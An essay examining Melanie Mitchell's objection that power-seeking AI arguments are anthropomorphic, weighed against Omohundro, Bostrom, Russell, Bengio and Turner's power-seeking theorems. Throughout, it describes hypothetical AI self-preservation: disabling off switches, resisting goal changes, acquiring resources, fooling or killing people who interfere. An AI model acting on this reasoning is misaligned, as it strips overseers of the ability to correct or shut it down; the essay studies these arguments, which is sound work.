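# Melanie Mitchell's anthropomorphism objection to arguments that AI will seek power

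## The argument that AI will seek power

Many researchers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence expect that a sufficiently capable system, with almost any goal, would try to stay switched on and gain resources. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell disagrees. She is a professor at the Santa Fe Institute who works on conceptual abstraction and analogy-making in AI systems (Santa Fe Institute profile, *Melanie Mitchell*), and her books include *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. In essays and public debates, she has objected that such predictions rely on anthropomorphism, attributing human traits such as desires or fears to machines that, in her view, want nothing. She has also objected that they treat intelligence as separable from values and common sense.

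Much of the case that AI poses an existential risk (a risk of human extinction, or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential) depends on the prediction Mitchell rejects, that AI will seek power. A machine with a badly chosen goal is much more dangerous if it works to stop its owners from turning it off.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out the argument in 2007 and 2008. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, refined it in 2012 and 2014, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, restated it for general readers in 2019.

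### Goals and drives

The argument concerns agents, which are systems that choose actions to bring about some outcome. In a March 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) calls any system intelligent if it tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. Neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms can all qualify. His running example is a chess-playing robot.

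A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, as the chess robot pursues winning games. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps to reach a final goal. The robot might look for a faster search algorithm, for example, but only because faster search would help it win more games.

A drive, in the ordinary sense, is different from both. It is a built-in motive, such as the human urge to survive, that does not depend on any further goal. Omohundro (2007) uses the word differently in *The Basic AI Drives*, the founding paper of this debate, which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008. There, "drives" are "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) says more explicitly that they are instrumental subgoals, which he calls drives because they appear in such a wide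 variety of systems.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, agreed with the underlying idea but disliked the word "drive", which suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He gave the example of filing a tax return. Most people have an instrumental goal of filing one, because failing to file brings trouble that interferes with other things they care about, but nobody would say they have a drive to file.

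### Any goal, at any level of intelligence

The argument starts from a final goal, so it matters which final goals a very intelligent machine could have. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at "prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A brilliant agent could therefore care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

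Bostrom's orthogonality thesis draws some support from David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact and still keep its original goal. Bostrom says the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong, as long as an agent could have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs recommend.

Bostrom also considers an imaginary man, invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit calls this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man might still plan flawlessly, and Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at planning. He treats objective morality the same way. Even if there are moral facts that any fully rational being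 would grasp and obey, a superb planner might lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

Russell gives a more everyday example in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. Making a self-driving car better at driving will not make it start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17.

The thesis is about what is possible. It does not predict that engineers will build sand-counters or imply that they could easily give a machine any goal they liked. The argument uses it to counter the reassurance that a clever enough machine would see its goal was foolish or cruel and drop it. The worry is greatest for a superintelligence, which Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines as an intellect that far exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes this definition,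 along with Bostrom's remark that it leaves open whether such an intellect would have any conscious experience.

### The robot that fetches coffee

Russell (2019) argues in *Human Compatible* that a robot could acquire the goal of self-preservation from an ordinary task. In his example, a person gives a robot the final goal of fetching coffee, and the robot is intelligent enough to predict that it would fail if someone switched it off on the way. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The robot therefore has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, and disabling its off-switch becomes an instrumental goal. This goal follows from the goal of fetching coffee and the fact that a switched-off robot can't fetch it, so nobody has to program it in.

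Russell gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. If nobody interferes, the robot has a 95 percent chance of delivering the coffee, but there is a 10 percent chance that somebody switches it off first. Leaving the switch alone therefore gives it a 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5 percent, chance of success. Disabling the switch takes a little time, which lowers the 95 percent to 94, but rules out any interruption. A robot that picks whichever plan is more likely to produce coffee will disable the switch. If there were no chance of interruption, the same robot would leave the switch alone, because doing so would give it a 95 percent chance of success instead of 94. Its calculation gives survival no value of its own, whereas the calculation of a robot with a true drive to survive would.

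This is why Russell calls Isaac Asimov's Third Law of Robotics, which orders robots to protect their own existence, completely unnecessary. In his magazine version of the argument, he writes that a superintelligent machine will take steps against the off-switch because it is pursuing the objective people gave it and knows that it will fail if they turn it off, not because it "wants to stay alive".

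Bostrom makes the general argument that an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future will, in many scenarios, have an instrumental reason to survive, because its later actions could make success more likely. He adds that even an agent designed to place no final value on its own survival would have this reason under a fairly wide range of conditions.

The reasoning is meant to apply to a fairly wide range of goals, but not all. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, concedes that it fails for perverse goals such as turning oneself off, though he considers these irrelevant to most real systems. How far a chess-playing robot would go to avoid being unplugged depends on what else its goal includes. Omohundro points out that a simple chess goal gives no negative weight to murder. If the roboticist keeps reaching for the plug, the robot has a reason to kill the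 roboticist and no reason not to.

### The other instrumental goals

Staying switched on is one item on a longer list. The 2008 paper has roughly six, and the chess robot can illustrate all of them:

1. Self-improvement. A better search algorithm pays off in every later game.
2. Rationality. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can travel in circles forever, spending fuel and getting nowhere by its own lights. Agents therefore have a reason to tidy their preferences into a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is.
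3. Keeping the utility function as it is. If programmers add checkers to the robot's goals, it will play less chess, so its present goal counts against the change.
4. Guarding the measure of success. Somewhere in the robot a register counts its wins. If its goal is to win actual games, pushing up the count by other means achieves nothing.
5. Self-protection.
6. Acquiring resources and using them efficiently. Money buys chess books, tutors and computing power, and Omohundro mentions robbing banks as one way to get it.

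Bostrom calls this pattern instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition. His version is more guarded than that of Omohundro, who expects self-improving systems to remove their irrationalities because a clever opponent could exploit them. Bostrom replies that an agent that expects no such opponent loses little by keeping a few incoherent beliefs, and saves effort. He adds that an agent with reliable expert advisers may not need much intelligence of its own.

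He also thinks that for software, preserving the final goal matters more than preserving the hardware it runs on. A program that can copy itself doesn't need to protect any particular machine, as long as something with the same final goal continues to exist.

Even a modest, harmless goal can look dangerous because it can give an agent a reason to keep acquiring resources. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only purpose is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32, becoming slightly more certain each time. If acquiring more resources has no downside for the agent and it finds no better use of its time, it never has a reason to stop.

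The better-known thought experiment has no such limit. Mitchell summarizes it fairly in her 2022 essay for Quanta Magazine, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*. A superintelligent AI given the goal of maximizing paperclip production uses its abilities to increase its own power and control until it has acquired all the world's resources for making paperclips, and humanity dies out. The AI bears people no ill will, but they might be threats to its plans, as Bostrom notes, and they are certainly physical resources.

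He says such an agent might behave well for a long time. An AI whose final goal is to calculate digits of pi would cooperate with people for as long as cooperation produced the most digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, it would stop cooperating at once, even though its goal had not changed.

### From useful subgoals to existential risk

Later writers usually call the pursuit of these subgoals power-seeking, which means acting to gain or keep the ability to achieve many different outcomes. Seeking money, computing power or freedom from interruption counts, since each is useful whatever the goal.

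An AI system with a reason to seek power would not necessarily cause a catastrophe. In their review of the arguments, *Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) describe how one could follow. AI systems might succeed in getting power because they are far more capable than people, because copying them costs little and makes them very numerous, or because people hand it over, as when a military lets AI control its drones. Conflict follows if the systems compete with humans for resources or disempower them to prevent interference. People might build such systems because companies and governments compete with one another, and because a system could look safe during development and become dangerous once in use.

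In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026), a critic of the argument, separates three claims about instrumental convergence that the argument's defenders often conflate. The weakest is that power would help agents with many different goals. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents would pursue it. The existential-risk argument needs a still stronger claim, that they would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad compares this with money, which would further many of his goals. He still would not rob a bank to get it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

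### What the argument assumes

The argument that a system given a task will try to preserve itself needs only three assumptions. The system has a goal, it plans ahead well enough to see that being switched off would mean failing, and it can affect whether people shut it down. It might do this by reaching the switch, persuading the person who holds it, or copying itself somewhere else.

The argument does not require the system to form its own goals, meaning goals that came from neither a user nor training. In the coffee example, a person supplies the goal. In current practice a goal may also come from training, and it may differ from the one the developers intended. Bales and colleagues describe a system that learned to play a boat-racing video game through reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a system according to feedback on its performance. The feedback came from a reward function,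 a rule that gives each state a number, which the agent tries to maximize over time. This function rewarded in-game points, and the boat went in circles collecting them instead of winning. Another system, trained to gather virtual apples and avoid monsters, learned to pick up shields and kept doing so where there were no monsters. Both behaviors came from training, though nobody intended them.

The argument also does not assume that AI systems feel fear or anything else. Bales and colleagues say that it does not depend on AI systems becoming conscious, acquiring personhood or having humanlike beliefs and desires. Accounts of the dispute often get this wrong, and the argument's defenders have made that mistake easy to make. Omohundro compares his chess robot to a human sociopath. Russell writes that the machine "is going to have those emotions anyway", and readers may miss the rest of the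 sentence, which describes the emotions as subgoals of whatever objective people build in.

Mitchell's essay in Quanta Magazine describes the imagined superintelligence as a machine with no goals or values of its own until humans insert them. She doubts that such a machine could be intelligent.

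## What Mitchell argues

Mitchell makes two claims against the argument that AI will seek power. The first is that people project agency and desires onto systems that use language, though today's systems have neither. The second is that human intelligence is inseparable from goals, values, a sense of self and a culture. She therefore expects that a machine with general intelligence would have to develop its goals through a social upbringing, and that nobody could simply "insert" them.

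### Projecting desires onto machines

Mitchell put the projection claim most bluntly in an interview with the Canadian news site The Hub, recorded before a public debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023. She said humans are "just programmed to project" intelligence, agency and goals onto systems that talk, "even if it's not really there". She called the systems of the day tools and said, "They have no desires. They don't want anything." One of her examples was a press report that GPT-4 had hired a human worker, which she said left out how much a person had steered the model.

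Mitchell had already objected to anthropomorphic language in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). There she revived computer scientist Drew McDermott's 1976 complaint about "wishful mnemonics", names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL that researchers give to parts of their programs. Someone who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed that it understands, which still needs to be proved. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 understands anything. Mitchell's modern example is a remark by Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, about the "goal" of AlphaGo, its Go-playing program. She writes that DeepMind's scientists know AlphaGo does not have goals in the way humans do, but that such shorthand can mislead the public and can shape how experts think about their own systems.

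If we apply McDermott's test to Russell's coffee robot and rename its goal G0034, the robot still disables its off switch. The new name removes the suggestion that the robot longs for coffee, but Russell's argument never needed that. The test works better against the hasty inference people make that a chatbot that writes about goals also chooses actions in order to bring something about.

Mitchell has since extended the complaint from single words to metaphors. In February 2026, she and the host of the podcast Many Minds discussed seven common metaphors for AI, drawing on an essay she had written for the journal Science. *Jagged Intelligence*, her June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, connects these metaphors to power-seeking. She suggests that the name "artificial intelligence" was the field's original sin. Two of its founders, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, had preferred "complex information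 processing", which is much harder to mistake for a mind. She argues that people who picture AI as an individual agent may fear that it will go "rogue" with "a humanlike impetus for power", and will want stricter rules than they would for a medical device. She writes that a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, has "no self-generated desires or motivations".

As the coffee robot illustrates, the argument from instrumental goals doesn't require an AI to have self-generated desires or a humanlike drive for power. Mitchell knows this. In an interview in *How Your Cheese-Powered Baby Trounces AI* (Nordell, 2025), she summarized the argument and then called the case for existential risk "a house of cards of assumptions". She singled out the assumption that an AI could be superintelligent and yet stand outside society, which no human does. This answer relies on a view of what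 intelligence is, rather than on the charge that people project human traits onto AI.

### Intelligence and values as one package

Mitchell set out that view in a 2019 New York Times essay, *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, which responded to Russell's *Human Compatible*. Russell had imagined a superintelligent climate-control system that is told to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to do so by reducing the human population to zero. Mitchell objected to imagining a machine that has the generality of a human mind and keeps the speed, precision and programmability of a computer, yet lacks common sense.

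Mitchell replied that human intelligence is tightly integrated, and that it would be hard to separate the rest of it from people's emotions and desires or from their strong sense of being autonomous selves. She argued that if anyone built a generally intelligent AI, its objectives would develop along with its other qualities, because it would be embedded in human society and culture. Her point most relevant to power-seeking is that its push to achieve those objectives would be "tempered by the common sense, values and social judgment" that general intelligence requires.

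Mitchell's most unusual support comes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast, and answered "perhaps not". Human neurons constantly perform complex calculations, but people can't use them directly to add up a grocery bill. Hofstadter saw no reason why an intelligent program should have better access to the circuits it runs on. If he was right, a machine that could really think might lose some of the mechanical abilities that make the imagined superintelligence frightening.

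But a program can get around this barrier by calling another program, which takes a fraction of a second, much as people who can't use their neurons as a calculator can buy one.

Mitchell presents her evidence most fully in the 2021 paper, where she draws on embodied cognition, the theory that thinking depends on the body. Neuroscience research suggests that the brain structures controlling cognition are richly linked to those controlling sensing and movement. Work in psychology and linguistics indicates that many abstract concepts rest on physical ones, as everyday metaphors like "grasping" an idea suggest. She adds that emotions and "irrational" biases, which people usually treat as obstacles to clear thought, may be part of what makes intelligence possible. She concludes that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a "pure rationality" that could exist without them.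 In her view, Bostrom's paperclip maximizer and Russell's climate machine both assume such a rationality.

In her 2022 essay for Quanta Magazine, Mitchell explicitly used this conclusion against the orthogonality thesis. She thought a general AI's goals would more likely be "a result of its own social and cultural upbringing". She also wrote that until scientists know how separable intelligence is from the rest of life, "we cannot even define the problem" of alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people actually want.

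In her March 2024 column for Science, Mitchell wrote that most cognitive scientists would agree that intelligence is a mixture of general and specialized capabilities, mostly adapted to a particular evolutionary niche, rather than a quantity that can be increased along a single scale. She added that people don't optimize fixed goals as the paperclip maximizer does, because their goals form out of innate needs and the society around them. Greater intelligence, she argued, gives people more insight into others' intentions and the likely effects of their own actions, and they can adjust what they do. She quoted the philosopher Katja Grace, who finds it laughable that almost any human goal would call for taking over the universe. She also used a version of Hofstadter's barrier to argue against the idea that an AI could quickly rewrite itself into a superintelligence. Humans can't easily re-engineer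 their own brains, and a human-level machine might not have easy access to its own software either.

This research is good evidence about people, but it is less clear how far it applies to other kinds of intelligence. Mitchell holds that brains evolved to control bodies, a view she calls controversial in both AI and psychology, according to Nordell. In 2019 she wrote, "I can't prove it, but I believe" that general intelligence can't be isolated from humanity's apparent shortcomings. Studies of humans can show that evolution produced one general intelligence by tying planning to feeling and social life, but not that every general intelligence needs the same ties. To refute Bostrom's thesis, Mitchell would have to show that a system can't become very good at planning without humanlike values, and the research she cites does not test that.

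### The debate with Russell

Mitchell debated Russell in 2021 on the Munk Debates podcast episode *The quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks*, with Russell arguing for the motion in the title and Mitchell against it. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, an independent researcher's account, they spent much of the time on the word "intelligence". Mitchell held that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean when they give it incomplete instructions. A machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to carry out a simple task would, she argued, lack common sense that even humans have, and it would be wrong to call it superhumanly intelligent.

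Russell answered with the orthogonality thesis and added that it seems very difficult to write down what people mean by "good" as a single objective for a machine to maximize.

The researcher thought that Russell used "intelligence" to mean the capacity to influence the future flexibly in the service of many goals, while Mitchell used it to mean something closer to being friendly or helpful. That seems partly right. If "intelligent" includes "sensible about human purposes", then a paperclip maximizer isn't intelligent, but that doesn't determine whether one could exist. Mitchell also thinks that machines without common sense will keep failing in unfamiliar situations, and whether that is true doesn't depend on how people define "intelligence".

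### The Toronto debate

In June 2023, Mitchell debated alongside Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks then at Meta, before a sold-out audience at Toronto's Roy Thomson Hall. They argued against the motion, given in Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* as "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, and Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, argued in favor.

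Mitchell criticized what she called the fallacy of "dumb superintelligence", in which a machine told to fix climate change does so by wiping out humanity. She argued that a machine smarter than people in every respect would understand why they had made the request and would know that they preferred to survive.

Mitchell also rejected the science fiction idea of malevolent machines. Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, summarizes her view on power-seeking as the claim that AI has no will of its own. Von Wendt, who sides with Bengio and Tegmark and admits to heavy bias, thought that neither Mitchell nor LeCun seemed very familiar with instrumental goals or the orthogonality thesis. He was wrong about Mitchell, who had explained both ideas in Quanta Magazine six months earlier.

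Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. The voting system then failed, so the organizers asked for the second vote by email. They first reported 61 percent for and 39 against, then corrected this to 64 and 36. Mitchell and LeCun won because their side gained support, but almost two-thirds of those voting still saw an existential threat. Von Wendt points out that outsiders don't know how many people answered the email. Under those conditions, a shift of three or four points is poor evidence.

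### LeCun's argument about domination

People sometimes credit Mitchell with an argument that belongs to LeCun, because the two argued on the same side. LeCun holds that the wish to dominate is a trait of social species. He told The Hub that evolution gave it to humans, baboons and chimpanzees but not to orangutans, and that engineers will build machines with "no desire for domination whatsoever". He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had argued in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019) that AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct. The psychologist Steven Pinker had earlier made a similar complaint, quoted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

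Arguments by LeCun and Zador and by Pinker sound like Mitchell's projection claim, but they contradict her view that intelligence and goals are inseparable. In Scientific American, LeCun and Zador say that intelligence "does not provide the goal itself, merely the means to achieve it". Pinker calls goals "extraneous to the intelligence itself". Bostrom, unlike Mitchell, could accept both statements.

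LeCun and Mitchell are unworried for conflicting reasons. LeCun thinks people will choose the machines' goals. Mitchell thinks people won't be able to choose them so easily, but that machines will acquire social judgment along with their goals. According to von Wendt's summary, LeCun also thought superintelligence was possible in the foreseeable future, and Mitchell did not.

### Understanding people and caring about them

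Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to Mitchell after the Toronto debate that "common sense" covers two things. One is knowledge of the world, such as that mice are smaller than elephants. The other is a sense of how one ought to act, such as that killing a friend for his belongings is wrong. Byrnes argues that a mind can have the knowledge without the motivation. High-functioning sociopaths, for example, know what other people consider wrong but aren't moved by it.

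The dumb-superintelligence argument has a gap. A superintelligent climate machine would surely know that people would rather survive, but whether it acted on that knowledge would depend on what it was trying to achieve. Mitchell has a good answer to stories in which an AI kills everyone through a misunderstanding, and Russell invited that answer by writing that his machine "believes the solution" is to eliminate people. She has no answer yet to a machine that understands that people want to survive but isn't trying to keep them alive.

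A commenter on *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* made the related point that an AI might see the difference between what people say and what they mean in their instructions, yet never revise the goals that training gave it. The commenter compared this to grown children, who often know exactly what their parents hoped they would want but want something else.

Mitchell could reply that understanding people and caring about them are inseparable because they develop together. That is probably true of most humans. But her evidence for the claim comes from humans, and some humans, such as sociopaths, can understand people without caring about them.

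Alignment researchers also object to the word "inserted". In Quanta Magazine, Mitchell lists among the premises of the risk argument that humans could insert any goal into a superintelligent AI. Her critics say much of the worry is that nobody knows how to do this. Russell had used the word earlier, warning of what happens "if we insert the wrong objective into the machine", but the risk argument doesn't depend on it. If goals grow out of training or upbringing in ways that designers can't control, they are more likely to come out wrong. Mitchell's account is reassuring only if a social upbringing produces decent goals fairly reliably. She offers no separate evidence that it would, and its results among humans are mixed.

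### Humans as a model for machines

Mitchell's two claims are also in tension. She warns against modelling machines on humans, but then uses humans to predict what a general AI must be like. She knows that such comparisons can mislead. In a talk recorded in the workshop report *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), she treated analogy as central to intelligence but warned that it often leads people to attribute too much to AI. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (July 2026), the first of her six principles for studying machine minds was to be aware of one's own anthropomorphic biases.

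The natural reading that makes Mitchell's claims consistent is that the warning applies to present systems and the prediction to future ones. Her wording supports this. She told The Hub that these systems have no agency of their own "right now", whereas the 2019 prediction concerns a generally intelligent AI that nobody had built. On this reading, she thinks general intelligence needs something like a body, drives and a society. Today's systems lack them, so they have no desires, and in The Yale Review she connects this lack to their bizarre and unpredictable errors. A future machine that had all of them would have desires too.

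That removes the contradiction, but it also means the reassurance that machines want nothing holds only until general AI is built. By Mitchell's description, a general AI would have desires and a strong sense of selfhood and autonomy. It would be surprising if such a machine were indifferent to being switched off. It might even want to survive in the way humans do, which Omohundro and Russell never assumed.

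The end date also matters more if it is close. In 2019 Mitchell expected generally intelligent AI to take "many decades, if not centuries". In late 2026 that forecast looks far too long. AI is solving long-standing problems in mathematics, and Mitchell told Quanta Magazine of its progress, "I never would've dreamed it".

Mitchell was surprised by how far AI had come just by training on huge amounts of human-made language and images. That progress counts somewhat against inseparability, because these systems gained many abilities without a body or a childhood. Mitchell can reply, as she does in The Yale Review, that the systems may be superb on one problem and poor on a similar one. But an agent with uneven abilities can still be good at planning.

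She also told Quanta Magazine that many people describe AI as an alien kind of intelligence, and that these systems learn and reason very differently from humans. The more alien they are, the less we can infer from human psychology about what a very capable one would have to value. In her 2024 Science column she compared predictions about superintelligence to astrobiology and said that predictions about things nobody has seen need theories based on general principles, but her case for inseparability rests mostly on one species, humans.

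A narrower claim, that humanlike general intelligence requires humanlike values, would fit better with her warning. At times she comes close to saying this, as when she wrote in 2019 of machines "that operate in our human world". The narrower claim is quite plausible, but it leaves out the machine that Bostrom and Russell worry about, which might be nothing like a person and still plan well enough to predict that it can't finish its task if someone turns it off.

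## The reply that self-preservation follows from having a goal

Before the Toronto debate, The Hub's interviewer asked Yoshua Bengio why an AI system would want to harm people when it has no intentions like theirs. Bengio replied that self-preservation is a very useful subgoal for almost any goal an agent could have: "If you want to achieve anything, you need to survive 'til then." He added that an agent that needs to survive may need to control its environment, which includes people, and might do so by pleasing or fooling them.

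This reply is compatible with Mitchell's remark, in the same set of interviews, that AI systems don't want anything, because Bengio was describing what would follow if a system had a goal. He didn't think GPT-4 was dangerous by itself. But if his reply is right, predicting that a system with a goal will try to survive doesn't require assuming that it has a human urge to survive.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2022) makes the same distinction in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He writes that the argument is that power is useful for pursuing objectives, not that "humans seek power, therefore AIs will too". He takes one version of the evolutionary objection more seriously. Evolution often selected directly for power-seeking, whereas engineers can try to train it out, and that might not be very hard.

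The argument's defenders have also warned against anthropomorphism. In a 2008 passage quoted in the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, imagines a map of all possible minds on which humans occupy one tiny circle. He says that the size of the rest "outlaws anthropomorphism as legitimate reasoning". Bostrom gave a similar warning in 2012. Both think the most dangerous anthropomorphic mistake is to expect a machine to share human decency. Mitchell came close to expecting this in an April 2024 interview with El País, when she said of a superintelligent system, "I don't believe that it wouldn't care about our values" (quoted in Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, 2025).

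### What counts as having a goal

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström defines an AI's goal as whatever it acts to achieve, so a machine can have a goal without feeling anything. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked him why a brilliant paperclip maximizer couldn't realize that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that switched would have had a different goal all along, something like making paperclips until a worthier goal turned up.

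Defining goals by behavior answers the charge of anthropomorphism, but it also means that no behavior could count against the derivation, because a machine that behaved differently would by definition have a different goal. For example, if a coffee robot lets someone switch it off when it could easily have prevented this, then by Häggström's definition fetching coffee wasn't its only goal. It is still an open question which real systems have the kind of goals the derivation needs.

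A system can behave as if it had a goal without trying to preserve itself. A thermostat behaves as if it wanted the room to be at 68 degrees, but it won't try to stop anyone from unplugging it. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes a spectrum from this thermostat to a system that upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire, all to keep the room at 68 degrees. She also describes a household robot made of a huge number of fixed responses, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It might tidy a house reliably, and an observer might say that it wants the house tidy. But it doesn't search for new ways to get a tidy house, so it has no reason to interfere with its off switch.

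The derivation therefore applies only to a planner that includes being switched off among the outcomes it compares. A chess program plans moves on the board but doesn't consider being unplugged. If a system does consider it, the derivation requires only that the system act as if it had a goal, whether or not it has any experiences.

### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which appeared at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2021. They cite Mitchell among the people who suspect that fears of power-seeking come from anthropomorphism, and reply that power-seeking tendencies arise "not from anthropomorphism, but from certain graphical symmetries" in the agent's environment.

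The setting is a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite number of states. The agent's action at each step determines the next state, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function over the states serves as the agent's goal. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward over time as possible. Turner and colleagues keep the world fixed and ask what optimal policies would do under many different reward functions.

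They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it with this formula:

$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

*s* is the agent's current state, *R* is a reward function, and *D* is a probability distribution over reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. *V\** is the total discounted reward an optimal policy would collect starting from *s*. The formula subtracts *R(s)*, the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front turns the remaining total into a weighted average of future rewards. POWER is how well the agent could expect to do from *s*, averaged over the goals it might have.

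In a simple example, an agent can either shut down, which is a single permanent end state, or stay on and then choose among three other permanent end states. Its reward depends only on which end state it reaches. If the four rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw, and staying on has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. Staying on is optimal with probability 3/4, because each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward and the agent can reach three of the four only by staying on.

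The symmetry argument gives the same answer without assuming that the rewards are uniformly distributed. Any four different numbers can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest number in 6 of them, and another end state gets it in the remaining 18. In any assignment that favors shutdown, swapping shutdown's number with that of any other end state reverses the agent's preference. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that when the options following one action include a relabeled copy of the options following another, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favor the first action as favor the second.

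The paper's phrase "most reward functions" refers to most rearrangements of rewards among states. This count doesn't reflect which rewards developers are likely to choose or which goals training is likely to produce.

Suppose instead that the reward for shutdown is uniform between 0 and 2, while the other three stay as they were. If the best of those three is *m*, shutdown is worse than *m* with probability *m*/2. Since *m* averages 3/4, staying on is now optimal with probability only 3/8. The agent has the same options as before, and only the likely goals have changed.

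The theorem still holds in this case. If the wider range belonged to one of the other three end states instead, staying on would be optimal with probability 7/8. Staying on is more likely than not to be optimal in three of the four possible placements, and the average over all four is 3/4 again. But if engineers have deliberately made shutdown attractive, the other three placements don't describe the agent they built.

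Turner and colleagues refute the claim that only a humanlike mind could have a reason to avoid shutdown, because their agent has no body, fear or evolutionary history. But they don't show that any particular AI system is likely to have such a reason, because that depends on its goals.

### From optimal policies to trained systems

Real AI systems don't follow optimal policies. A year after the conference, Turner made this point himself in Turner and Tadepalli (2022), *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which cautions that the real world isn't fully observable and that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. The paper replaces optimality with a weaker condition, that a system's decision-making is "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing its settings can redirect it towards different outcomes. If more of those outcomes require the agent to stay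 on, more of the settings will lead it to stay on. Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to policies learned in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The result covers many imperfect decision-makers, but it is still about the number of possible settings and doesn't show which ones developers will end up with.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) account for training by defining a "training-compatible goal set", which contains every goal consistent with the rewards the agent received in training. They assume that the agent learns one of these goals and then faces a choice about shutdown in a new situation. The same kind of counting argument can still apply because training doesn't settle how the agent values outcomes it never met. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown.

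This is an improvement because it considers only the goals consistent with the agent's training instead of all imaginable goals. But Krakovna and Kramar assume that training gives the agent a goal that carries over to the new situation, which anyone who shares Mitchell's doubts would question. Even if training does give the agent such a goal, it may make some of the consistent goals much more likely than others. For example, a system that has learned to accept shutdown in a thousand situations might well accept it in the next one.

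### What the theorems leave out

One of Thorstad's objections to the theorem is that avoiding shutdown would help an AI that was already trying to disempower humanity, but this doesn't show that an AI would try. Power in Turner's sense is also compatible with kindness, since having more options would help an agent that wants to save the whales.

Thorstad also objects with a thought experiment he calls Dreamland. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it. In the four-state example, replacing shutdown with seven harmless end states would cut the probability that staying on is optimal from 3/4 to 3/10. Thorstad says defenders must either accept this, which would make the danger easy to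 fix, or say that a sophisticated agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case they can't rely on counting states.

The second answer seems right, and it weakens the theorem as a source of probabilities. But it doesn't refute Bengio's simpler argument. When an agent has a task to finish, the differences between the things it could do while running matter to the task, while the differences between ways of counting sheep don't.

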